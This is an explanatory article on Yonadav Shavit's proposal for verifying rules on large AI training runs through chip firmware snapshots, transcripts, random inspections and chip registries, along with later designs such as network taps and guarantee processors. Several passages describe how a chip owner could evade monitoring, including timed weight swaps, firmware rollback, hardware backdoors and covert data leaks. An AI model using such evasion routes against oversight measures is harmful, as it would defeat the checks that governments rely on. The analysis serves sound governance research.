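# Yonadav Shavit's compute monitoring scheme for verifying rules on large AI training runs

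## What the scheme is meant to verify

Compute monitoring is a proposed way to enforce rules on the development of large AI models by watching the chips that train them. In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard, published a detailed design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* The design is meant to give governments high confidence that nobody has used large numbers of AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. An AI chip here is a specialised data-centre processor with fast links to other chips, unlike the graphics card in a gaming computer. Firmware, the low-level software built into each chip, would occasionally save a trace of the model in the chip's memory. Developers would keep records that account for those traces, and governments would track who owns the chips.

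The Chinchilla in the title is a language model that the AI laboratory DeepMind trained using 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs and presented in 2022. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total measures the size of a training run. *Transformative AI and Compute* compares this total to the distance of a trip, which takes more or less time depending on the vehicle. Catching a Chinchilla means detecting a training run of that size that broke the rules.

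### How a large run works, and what an outsider sees

A neural network consists of a very long list of numbers, its weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Training starts from random weights. The computer feeds the network a batch of text, compares its guess at each next fragment of a word (a token) with the token that really follows, and works out how a small change in each weight would have reduced the error. Then it makes those changes. In the simplest version

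new weights = old weights − η × g,

where g, the gradient, holds the slope of the error for every weight, and η, the learning rate, is one of the settings that the developer chooses. A large run repeats this many thousands of times.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOPs per weight per token. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion comes to 5.9 × 10²³, close to DeepMind's figure. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of that time, can do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second. If a training run gets 40 per cent of that in practice, one chip would need about 146 years to train Chinchilla, and a thousand chips would need 53 days. The chips can't work separately, because the weights alone fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each and the larger version of the A100 holds only 80. The developer therefore splits the weights across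 chips, which need fast links to exchange results at every step.

Very little of this is visible from outside. A training run on medical articles can use the same building, chips and amount of electricity as a run on code for breaking into computers. Fist, Khan and colleagues mention power meters in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* as a way to infer what type of work a data centre is doing. A meter might distinguish training from serving customers, but it seems unlikely to distinguish one body of training text from another. The runs differ in their data, settings and weights, which are what a developer most wants to keep from competitors and foreign governments.

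Hashes partly solve this problem. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256 standard. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing one digit gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. A developer who hands over a hash therefore commits to the file without revealing it. If an inspector later has grounds to see the file, anyone can recompute the hash to check whether the developer has changed the contents.

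### Prover, Verifier and covert adversary

In Shavit's scheme, the Prover is the company or state that owns the chips and must show that it followed the rules. The Verifier, which may be a regulator, a rival state or an international body, checks this and can ask for records and access to chips. Shavit treats the Prover as a "covert adversary", a concept that the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced in 2007. Such a party may gain from cheating, but will cheat only if it expects to still look compliant.

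That assumption means detection need not be certain to deter violations. Suppose the Prover gains G from a violation that goes unnoticed and loses L if the Verifier catches it. Cheating is not worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds G/(G + L). If the loss is nine times the gain, that threshold is 10 per cent. But a state that expects a decisive military advantage from a forbidden model has an enormous G, so deterring it would require near-certain detection.

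Within one country, the Verifier can rely on the law. A government can fine or prosecute a company, and it can require the company to keep records, as it already does with banks. No such authority exists between countries, and a state submits to inspection because it gets something in return. Shavit's precedent is the START treaties on nuclear arms, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles in exchange for assurance that the United States was observing the same limits. Harack and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on whether the parties can verify them.

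Shavit's scheme uses "verify" in the same sense as nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" (25 kilograms of uranium-235, in the case of highly enriched uranium) within a set time, which is one month for material that is nearly ready for use in a weapon. It does not promise to detect every smaller loss. Shavit's scheme measures violations in FLOPs and aims to catch those above a certain size, with high probability and soon enough to act on them.

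Chips are harder to police than uranium in some respects, because they emit no radiation and ordinary businesses buy them in huge numbers for lawful purposes. But secrets may be easier to protect during AI inspections. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a human inspector remembers what they saw when examining a warhead, whereas both sides can read an inspection program line by line beforehand and make sure it reports only the agreed result.

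### Which rules the Verifier could check

Shavit's design can check a training run's total compute, its data, its settings, and how well the finished model does on tests. Total compute is the simplest of these to write into a rule, but it is a rough guide to what a model can do. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, so a limit in FLOPs alone would have treated the two the same. Gopher had four times as many weights, but Chinchilla did better on most tests because it saw far more text. Earlier work had favoured enlarging models about three times faster than their training data, as *Thoughts on Chinchilla* recounts, and DeepMind found that the two should grow in equal proportion.

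The other properties allow narrower rules. A government could forbid training on code for attacking computers, either for all models or only for those above some size. It could limit how much of a run uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The mildest rule would require developers to report every run above a threshold. A stricter one would require particular tests or safeguards for certain kinds of run, and the strictest would be caps and bans. The same scheme can verify compliance with all of these rules, so governments could build it before they agree on what to prohibit.

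The scheme cannot verify some rules. A training transcript cannot establish what the developer intended to do with the model, and tests measure only the abilities they elicit. Shavit's scope is also narrower than what later writers mean by verification. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations Scientific Advisory Board, says that one party might attest to safety testing, safeguards and the uses of a finished model, as well as the properties of a training run.

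### From a chip to a verdict

The scheme works as a chain of five guarantees.

1. Governments track AI chips, so the Verifier knows which ones the Prover owns.
2. Each chip saves weight snapshots at random moments. A snapshot copies whatever part of the weights the chip's memory holds at the time.
3. The Verifier inspects a random sample of chips, large enough that a big run would very probably turn up on at least one of them.
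4. For every snapshot the Prover supplies a training transcript, the record of the run's data, settings and saved intermediate weights, and the Verifier confirms that this training really produced the snapshot.
5. The Verifier compares the transcript with the rules.

A cheat needs to defeat only one of the scheme's guarantees, by getting hold of chips that nobody tracks, stopping chips from logging, escaping the sample, or passing off a false transcript as the real one. If each guarantee held with a probability of 90 per cent, given that the ones before it held, the scheme would catch 59 per cent of violations. Repeated inspections make a violation more likely to show up in the sample, but they don't help with chips missing from the register.

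A violator could also refuse to cooperate or say that the records have vanished. Shavit treats refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, since otherwise the easiest way to cheat would be to delete the transcript. A covert adversary therefore gains nothing from stonewalling, because it would no longer appear compliant. Honest developers must store their records carefully for as long as an inspector might ask for them, because a company that loses a transcript in a disk failure looks just like one that destroyed it.

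When a state no longer cares how it looks, the rule can only alert other countries. North Korea expelled the nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month. Other countries knew immediately, but it still tested a bomb in 2006.

### What the paper leaves out

Shavit deliberately excludes consumer devices, because their slow connections make them poorly suited to large training runs and monitoring them would intrude on private homes. The scheme also misses small runs, since a job that uses a few chips for a few days will rarely show up in a sample. Missing small runs becomes a bigger problem over time. As training methods improve, developers need fewer FLOPs to reach the same capability, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

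The Verifier learns how a model was trained, but the scheme does not control what happens to the model afterward, including who uses it. The finished weights are a file that a thief can copy or the owner can give away, and running them takes far fewer chips than training did.

The paper also states explicitly that the system it describes is unfinished. It breaks a very large problem into narrower technical ones and leaves several open, including how to prove that a transcript is authentic when the Prover is willing to spend heavily on a forgery.

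### Reception and the position in late 2026

In April 2023 Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, wrote on Twitter that the paper "feels like the best AI governance proposal I can recall seeing". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *What would a compute monitoring plan look like*, was more concerned with who would hold the power, and noted that regulators at least have clear remits, which other parts of government may lack. Shavit later wrote a doctoral thesis on verifying claims about large training runs and then joined OpenAI. According to the profile *Yonadav Shavit (Yo)* on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Shavit has worked on national security policy at OpenAI, which has included dealings with the American and British government institutes that test AI models.

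Governments have since discussed the risks of AI, but have not yet taken up rules on large training runs. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that by September 2026 fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting of Presidents Trump and Xi. The two met again in November. China's account of that meeting called for keeping AI "always under human control", and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. It does not mention chips or the monitoring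 of training runs. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government is putting this international effort ahead of a domestic AI law. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) judges that the effort needs the support of the United States and China.

No state appears to have adopted monitoring of the kind Shavit described. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to notify the European Commission above a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 17 times Chinchilla's training compute, but it relies on them to declare their own runs. In November 2026, Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, was still arguing for a more modest system than Shavit's, in which companies would regularly report how they use their compute and outside auditors would check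 the reports. Researchers are still working on international verification, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) has both Chinese and Western authors. Fist and colleagues estimate that barely 50 people worldwide work in the field, and they call none of its technology mature. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it.

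## Logging what a chip has been doing

The scheme requires each chip in a large run to leave a record that its owner can't rewrite afterwards. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes making that record from the model's weights. During training, each chip's fast memory holds up-to-date weights for part of the model, because the chip needs them to compute the next step. There are millions or billions of these values, and practically no other run would arrive at the same ones, so a copy of them works as a fingerprint of the run.

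### One snapshot, step by step

Take one chip among the thousands in a run. On every clock cycle its firmware makes a random draw with a tiny chance of success. In Shavit's worked examples the draw succeeds about once every ten days, and then:

1. The firmware interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
2. It copies the weights in the chip's memory to the host, the ordinary processor that manages the chip, and the host saves them in the Prover's own storage.
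3. It computes a hash of the same weights.
4. It either writes the hash to a small permanent memory on the chip, which only the firmware can change, or signs the hash with the chip's private key and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts. In the second case the chip can't resume until the server confirms receipt.

Keeping the hash on the chip suits data centres that have no connection to outside networks. Either way, the weights stay with the Prover, and the Verifier gets only the hash. The hash commits the Prover to those exact weights, so if the Verifier later demands them, the Prover must produce the true copy or fail the check. The snapshot shows what was in memory but not how it got there, so the Prover also needs a training transcript.

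If snapshots came on a schedule, the Prover could load harmless weights just beforehand and restore the real ones afterwards. Because there is a new random draw on every cycle, a chip that logged a minute ago is as likely to log in the next second as one that last logged three weeks ago, so the Prover can't use the time since the last snapshot to predict the next one. The drawback is that some chips go a long time without logging. At 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip has an e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, chance of logging nothing in 30 days.

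Pausing one chip to take a snapshot can hold up the whole run, because the chips wait for each other at every step. Suppose a snapshot takes two seconds, roughly the time to copy 80 gigabytes at 40 gigabytes a second. A run on 10,000 chips that paused 1,000 times a day would lose about 2 per cent of its time. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would lose about a fifth. Chips in larger clusters would therefore need to log less often, and Shavit recommends the lowest rate that still reliably catches a large run. A central server could order fewer snapshots, but then the Prover might notice the order and swap the weights before the chip acted on it.

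### What the chip needs

The logging firmware is useless if the Prover can replace it. The chip must therefore refuse to start with firmware that lacks the chipmaker's signature, and the chipmaker must sign only versions that log. Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards. In March 2021 it accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit on one of them, and owners could keep using that driver. To prevent this, a monitored chip would have to refuse to go back to an older version, even one with a valid signature. It would also have to report its firmware version well before an inspection, or the Prover could install the logging version just before it.

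The chip's private key needs protection too, since anyone who extracts it can sign false logs. Many chips already in use lack some of these features. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find many of them.

### Gaps in the log

The firmware has to locate the weights in memory, but every training program arranges memory differently. Shavit suggests logging the regions that the Prover claims hold weights, together with the running code, so that an inspector can check the claim later. A more intrusive option is to let chips run only code that a trusted server has approved, as Apple does with iPhone apps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, proposes that the Prover declare the memory locations in a fixed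 format when loading a job. Software on the chip would then check the declaration against the code and the data. The paper lists deliberate disguise of the weights by the Prover as an open research problem.

AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which produces no weights to log. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell such jobs from training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers have since reached 95 per cent accuracy at recognising AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic. However, nobody has systematically tested them against a chip owner who is trying to fool them.

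Until someone solves this, the Verifier has to exempt some chips from logging, and Shavit would also like to spare education and small-scale research the burden of logging. These exemptions weaken the guarantee considerably, because the Verifier can confirm only that no forbidden run took place on the chips the Prover agreed to have monitored. Restricting the links between exempt chips would make them less useful for large runs, but the Verifier would then need a way to confirm how the data centre had wired them.

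The chipmaker writes the firmware, so if it colludes with the Prover, it can sign a version with a hidden way to turn logging off. A government checking a company may not worry much about this, but it matters a great deal when the Prover is a state with its own chip industry.

### Trusting a rival's chip

Shavit concedes that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security, but argues that the Verifier only needs to detect tampering afterwards. Most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip's packaging shows when it has been opened. A large violation also requires many altered chips, and the Verifier needs to find only one of them. Ansari agrees that even a state with a specialised laboratory couldn't realistically alter thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari sees a greater danger in a backdoor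 inserted during design or manufacture, because it would affect a whole production run at once.

Physical inspection is a poor defence against that, because a chip shows no marks of tampering if it left the factory with a backdoor, or if its owner exploited a firmware bug or worked out its key by measuring its power use. Shavit treats supply-chain attacks as beyond the paper's scope, but recommends open-source designs for the chip's security component so that a suspicious state can look for backdoors itself. Baker and colleagues add that the state would still have to confirm that the open-source component controls the chip and isn't a decoy.

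The security record of commercial chips isn't reassuring. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting data and verifying firmware. Manufacturers can patch firmware but usually not the silicon, and replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

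Naci Cankaya (2026), in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, goes further and recommends that researchers mostly stop trying to build complex chips that two rival states can both trust. Researchers have shown that an attacker can plant a backdoor by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding circuitry or changing the layout. Such a backdoor is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have worked on mutually trusted electronics for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

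Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. Laboratories can strip a random sample of chips layer by layer and compare each layer with the published design, and some research suggests that this could expose even subtle analogue backdoors. Backdoors that leave the layout unchanged are the hardest to find this way. Baker and colleagues too expect that on-chip logging will have unrepairable flaws unless governments make a major effort.

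Shavit's answer therefore seems adequate for a regulator that trusts the chipmaker and is checking a domestic company. It is not adequate for checks between the United States and China, at least with today's chips.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and proposed six largely independent layers of verification, one of which is on-chip logging. Each layer could detect violations by itself if fully developed.

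| Layer | What it records | Does it fit existing chips? | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Code, data and weights, from the inside | Only chips with strong enough features | Chipmakers sell versions that are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, servers or buildings | Yes, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Other industries use taps; analysis for AI is unfinished |
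| Analogue sensors | Power draw, temperature, electromagnetic signals | Yes | No complete method for inferring the work from the readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Needs no change to chips | Established in other fields |
| Interviews with staff | Answers to agreed questions | Needs no change to chips | Established in other fields |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, hacking | Needs no change to chips | Established in other fields |

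The human layers could start soonest. They also protect the technical layers, because anyone who designs a backdoor or swaps a chip is a potential witness. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a large project can involve many such people. However, a government can limit knowledge of a violation to a small group it watches closely, and Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of potential witnesses further. They expect Provers to be able to get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

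### Add-on processors

One way to avoid relying on the AI chip is to put a second, simpler processor next to it. In a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, this "guarantee processor" shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors the instructions and data going in and out of the chip. It can count operations and record hashes of the training data. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the guarantee processor erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip.

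The guarantee processor is itself a chip that rival blocs would have to trust. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that the blocs could design it together or each supply their own. With separate processors, all data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would then be useless without a matching one in the other. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors, so Aarne and Petrie also suggest nesting one bloc's enclosure inside another's.

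They would also have inspectors test a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors test a share p of all devices, the chance that at least one of n bad ones lands in the sample is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Testing one device in a thousand would give a 63 per cent chance of sampling at least one from a batch of 1,000 bad devices, which is enough to train a model like Chinchilla. The test also has to detect that a sampled device is bad, which Cankaya considers an unsolved problem.

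Engineers could fit some versions around existing servers, but observing all the traffic between AI chips would require changes to the networking hardware, which often comes in the same package as the chip. Funding for the idea has included $4.1 million in research grants in 2024, but Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured the design or tested it against physical attack. Nobody had published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip, either.

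### Network taps

Network taps copy or fingerprint the data passing along a cable. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use them. Cankaya makes taps the main source of evidence because installers can add them to a working data centre and a device that only computes hashes can be very simple.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) sets out a detailed design. Its gateway sits where the data centre connects to the outside world. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either, and hashes the contents. Only the hashes go to the Verifier. A passive splitter, essentially two fused glass fibres, gives the Prover an identical copy of that signal, so the Prover can recompute the hashes and confirm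 that nothing else is leaving. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to one before either reveals theirs, and the device combines the two. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, only optical parts that both can inspect.

A language model has only around 200,000 possible tokens, so a Verifier who received a hash of a single token in a predictable format could identify the token by hashing every option. The design therefore needs to hash at least ten tokens together, or many packets at once.

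The figures are mostly estimates. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would send out about 40 gigabytes a second in a common but wasteful format. Storing a year of that traffic would take 1,260 petabytes of hard drives, costing about €22.5 million. Cankaya and colleagues put this at under 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. They built a Python simulation but no hardware. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/8,000 of the estimated traffic, but other groups have built devices that clean up traffic at 100 gigabits a second on a single link.

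The largest leak identified is through the model's answers. Because of rounding differences between chips, repeating a computation may not give exactly the same output, and a Prover could hide data in those differences. A cluster of 200,000 chips at full use could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Replaying the computation exactly would prevent most of this leakage.

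A more basic limitation for Shavit's purpose is that a gateway at the edge of the data centre monitors only what enters and leaves, while a training run happens inside. The design aims to stop the Prover from getting the results out, but a hidden model could still do useful work inside the building and send out very short answers. Monitoring the training itself requires taps on the much faster links between chips, probably recording only random samples, and engineers are still testing whether that is practical. In the discussion under the draft, Cankaya suggests first verifying how finished models are used, and auditing those models after the fact, until training verification is ready. The edge gateway can therefore complement weight snapshots but not replace them. It also depends on guards and sensors to ensure that no other cable, radio signal or power line carries data out.

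False alarms are another problem, because a software bug or a stray cosmic ray can stop a hash from matching, just as cheating can. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a procedure for investigating mismatches, but doesn't specify one. One commenter replied that a cheat could hide among the false alarms until the Verifier learned to ignore them.

### Timed memory challenges

A memory challenge tests what a machine has in memory at a given moment. The Verifier fills the memory with incompressible random data, then requests pieces of it from unpredictable positions and measures how long each answer takes. If the Prover has kept a hidden model in that memory, some of the random data must be stored elsewhere, and fetching it takes longer. Reading local memory takes around 0.1 microseconds, compared with one or two microseconds from another server and several from a fast disk.

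This method works on existing chips and doesn't depend on accurate reports from their firmware. But it shows only that the memory holds nothing else at that moment, and it gives no record of earlier training. It also interrupts normal work. Filling the memory of a few hundred chips takes tens of minutes, and clearing the disks as well takes hours. Researchers have demonstrated related checks with a timing device close to the memory. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's, and treats the method as an optional addition to taps. The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun early experiments on wiping memory this way.

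### How long the hardware would take

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and found that those a treaty would need most are among the least mature. Ansari puts proof-of-training protocols, including Shavit's, in the category that still requires research. For on-chip mechanisms, Ansari repeats a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work had started in December 2026, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari's ratings are based on one person's reading of the literature, and the estimate doesn't cover taps. Cankaya's design goal is for taps to be ready for installation within weeks or months, but nobody has yet built the complete system.

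## How many chips to inspect, and which chips are missed

A Verifier can't examine every chip in a large country, so Shavit's scheme relies on random samples. The inspector visits the data centre, or the owner takes out the storage drives and sends the server to a neutral site. In either place, the inspector checks the chip's serial number against the register, copies the hashes from its log and looks for signs of tampering. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* calculates how many inspections the Verifier needs.

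### The sampling rule

Suppose the Prover owns C chips, each of which can do a FLOPs per day. A run of H FLOPs lasting T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a chip picked at random took part in the run with probability H/(aTC). It must also have logged a snapshot. If chips log f snapshots a day on average, the chance that one logs nothing in the Tm days between inspection rounds is e^(−f·Tm). The probability that one sampled chip incriminates the Prover is therefore

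q = (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)).

If the Verifier samples n chips over the whole run, all of them miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To detect the run with probability p, the Verifier needs (1 − q)ⁿ to be at most 1 − p. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − q), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives n ≥ ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − q). There are T/Tm inspection rounds during the run, so each round needs

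s ≥ [ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − q)] × (Tm/T)

chips. The derivation in the paper's appendix misses the reversal and ends with a maximum number of samples instead of a minimum, but the formula in the main text is right.

OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs to train. Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day, so 121 H100s at full speed would finish the run in 30 days. If the Prover owns 1,000 H100s, a random chip has a 12.1 per cent chance of having taken part. With 0.1 snapshots a day and monthly inspections, 95 per cent of the chips that took part will have logged at least one snapshot, so q, the chance that a random chip holds a snapshot from the run, is 11.5 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, the Verifier needs to inspect 18.8 chips a month, or 229 a year. The paper's table gives 243 because it replaces ln(1 − q) with −q, which overstates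 the number of chips needed, but only slightly when q is small.

It also makes the rule easier to read:

inspections per year ≈ 365 × ln(1/(1 − p)) × aC / (H × (1 − e^(−f·Tm))).

The length of the run, T, drops out of the formula because a cheat who uses half as many chips for twice as long is half as likely to be caught in each round but faces twice as many rounds. Shavit checked this for runs up to 100 times longer and found that the chance of detection fell by less than 5 per cent. In the GPT-3 example it falls from 90 per cent to just under 89. A cheat who uses more chips for less time is more likely to be caught. The run still produces about 363 snapshots, but they are spread over more chips, so a random sample is more likely to include a chip that holds one.

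### What a low threshold costs

The number of inspections grows with the total computing power in the stock and falls as the threshold rises. Several companies could each lend a few chips to a shared run, perhaps because their government told them to, and the run would then be a tiny part of each company's stock. Shavit therefore proposes treating all the world's chips as one stock and sampling from that. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a threshold of about 10²⁵ FLOPs, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

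In July 2026 The New York Times, quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*, put the number of AI chips in data centres at about 20 million. The figure comes from the research group Epoch AI. If all of them were H100s, a forbidden run lasted 90 days, and the Verifier inspected monthly for a 90 per cent chance of detection, the costs would be:

| Threshold H (FLOPs) | Chips in the run | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
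|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 128,600 | 1,500 | 2 |
| 10²⁶ | 12,860 | 15,300 | 15 |
| 10²⁵ | 1,286 | 153,000 | 153 |
| 10²⁴ | 129 | 1.5 million | 1,530 |

These numbers are probably already too low. The newspaper expected the stock to double about every nine months, which would bring it to 28 million by December 2026 and raise every inspection figure by 40 per cent. Newer chips are also faster. Josh You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that the chipmaker Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s per chip. A cheat would choose the fastest chips because the run would then need fewer of them.

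A few inspectors could still watch for the very largest runs, but some proposed limits are far lower. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers such AI likely to kill everyone if developers build it under current conditions. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs and further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, so training Chinchilla would be legal under supervision. To catch a 10²² run by sampling alone, inspectors would need to make about 150 million visits a year, more than seven for every chip in the world. The draft relies instead on moving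 chips into declared sites and watching those sites continuously.

### How much certainty a treaty needs

By comparison, raising the chance of detection from 90 to 99 per cent only doubles the number of inspections needed, and raising it to 99.9 per cent triples it. A treaty against models that do harm gradually might need a much lower chance of detection. If the Verifier had a 50 per cent chance of catching each run, a country that made four forbidden runs would have only a 6 per cent chance of getting away with all of them.

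Scher and colleagues can't accept those odds, because they think one hidden project could kill everyone. But more sampling can't make detection nearly certain, because it covers only registered chips. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a forbidden run uses only unregistered chips, the overall chance of detection can't exceed 90 per cent.

One alternative is to forbid only what the parties can detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. For AI, this approach would mean a high threshold. MIRI deliberately gave detectability little weight when setting its thresholds. Its main concern is that nobody knows how much training a dangerous model needs, so it argues that the limit should be well below the amount used for today's leading models.

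### How soon the Verifier would know

If the rules allow runs of up to H FLOPs, a snapshot from the first H FLOPs doesn't prove a violation, because the Prover might have stopped at the limit. Only later snapshots do, and a run that goes slightly over the limit produces very few of them. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H. To catch every run of 10²⁵ FLOPs, the Verifier has to set H at half that and inspect twice as many chips. Shavit considers the gap between H and 2H tolerable, because a model's error falls slowly as training compute grows.

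The guarantee also allows detection to come up to Tm days after the run has ended, a month in these examples. By then the Prover may have copied the weights. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a portable drive. The Verifier would know that someone had broken the rules and could punish them, but couldn't be sure of finding every copy.

For earlier warning, the Verifier can lower the threshold H and inspect on a rolling basis. Cutting H from 10²⁷ FLOPs to a quarter of that would mean about 6,100 inspections a year, which six inspectors could do. Weekly rounds would nearly double the yearly total, because half of the chips in the run would not yet have logged anything when the inspector came. Early warning therefore looks practical for the largest runs, but not for runs of 10²⁴ FLOPs on a big cluster. Scher and colleagues estimate that 10,000 H100s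 can finish such a run in 1.2 days, so only continuous monitoring would be fast enough.

### A directory of chips

All these figures depend on the Verifier knowing which chips exist. Shavit proposes a directory that would record the owner of every AI chip, starting at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the size that efficient AI chips need. Monitors would film the key machines in each plant and count the silicon wafers coming out. Other firms then cut the wafers into chips and package them, often elsewhere, so the wafers would need secure transport and a record of who holds them at each step. The last holder would be responsible for any that go missing. When a finished chip reaches its buyer, the directory would link its serial number to the buyer, who would have to report any resale or damage.

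Random inspections check the directory as well as the logs, because an owner who has secretly sold a chip can't produce it for inspection. In the rare case that an owner reports losing many chips, the international body would investigate.

The AI chip industry is unusually easy to monitor because it depends on a few companies. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Two or three companies dominate the market for the specialised memory that AI chips need. A country building a secret plant would have to obtain this equipment or develop its own, though China already makes some notable AI chips domestically.

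A draft treaty gives governments 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners must announce transfers 14 days ahead. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction, since otherwise someone might report chips as scrap and then repair them.

### Chips missing from the directory

A directory that starts with new chips misses all the older ones. Shavit expected these to matter less as better chips replaced them, and growth has been fast enough to support this, with Epoch AI estimating that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of missing chips, not their share of the total. This seems right for a fixed limit in FLOPs, because a cluster big enough for a forbidden run stays big enough when others buy more chips.

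Smuggled chips are one example of this problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A single cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in under four months, and a cluster of a million could do it in 12 days. Many different buyers probably own the smuggled chips, and gathering them would attract attention. But a government that wanted a secret project would have a good reason not to declare them.

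Comparing the directory with outside estimates of production won't reveal a gap of 100,000 H100s, which is half a per cent of 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* draws on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its ranges run from about two thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

Investigators would have to look for the chips themselves. Scher and colleagues suggest going through several years of sales records and posing as buyers on the black market. They would pay owners to hand chips in, including broken ones. Large sites also need a lot of electricity, and satellites can see the power lines, so inspectors might visit aluminium smelters to make sure that none of them is a disguised data centre. Small clusters are much harder to find, as the draft's own estimates show:

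| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOPs | How easy to find | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | May be quite difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Probably not reliably | Year 2 |

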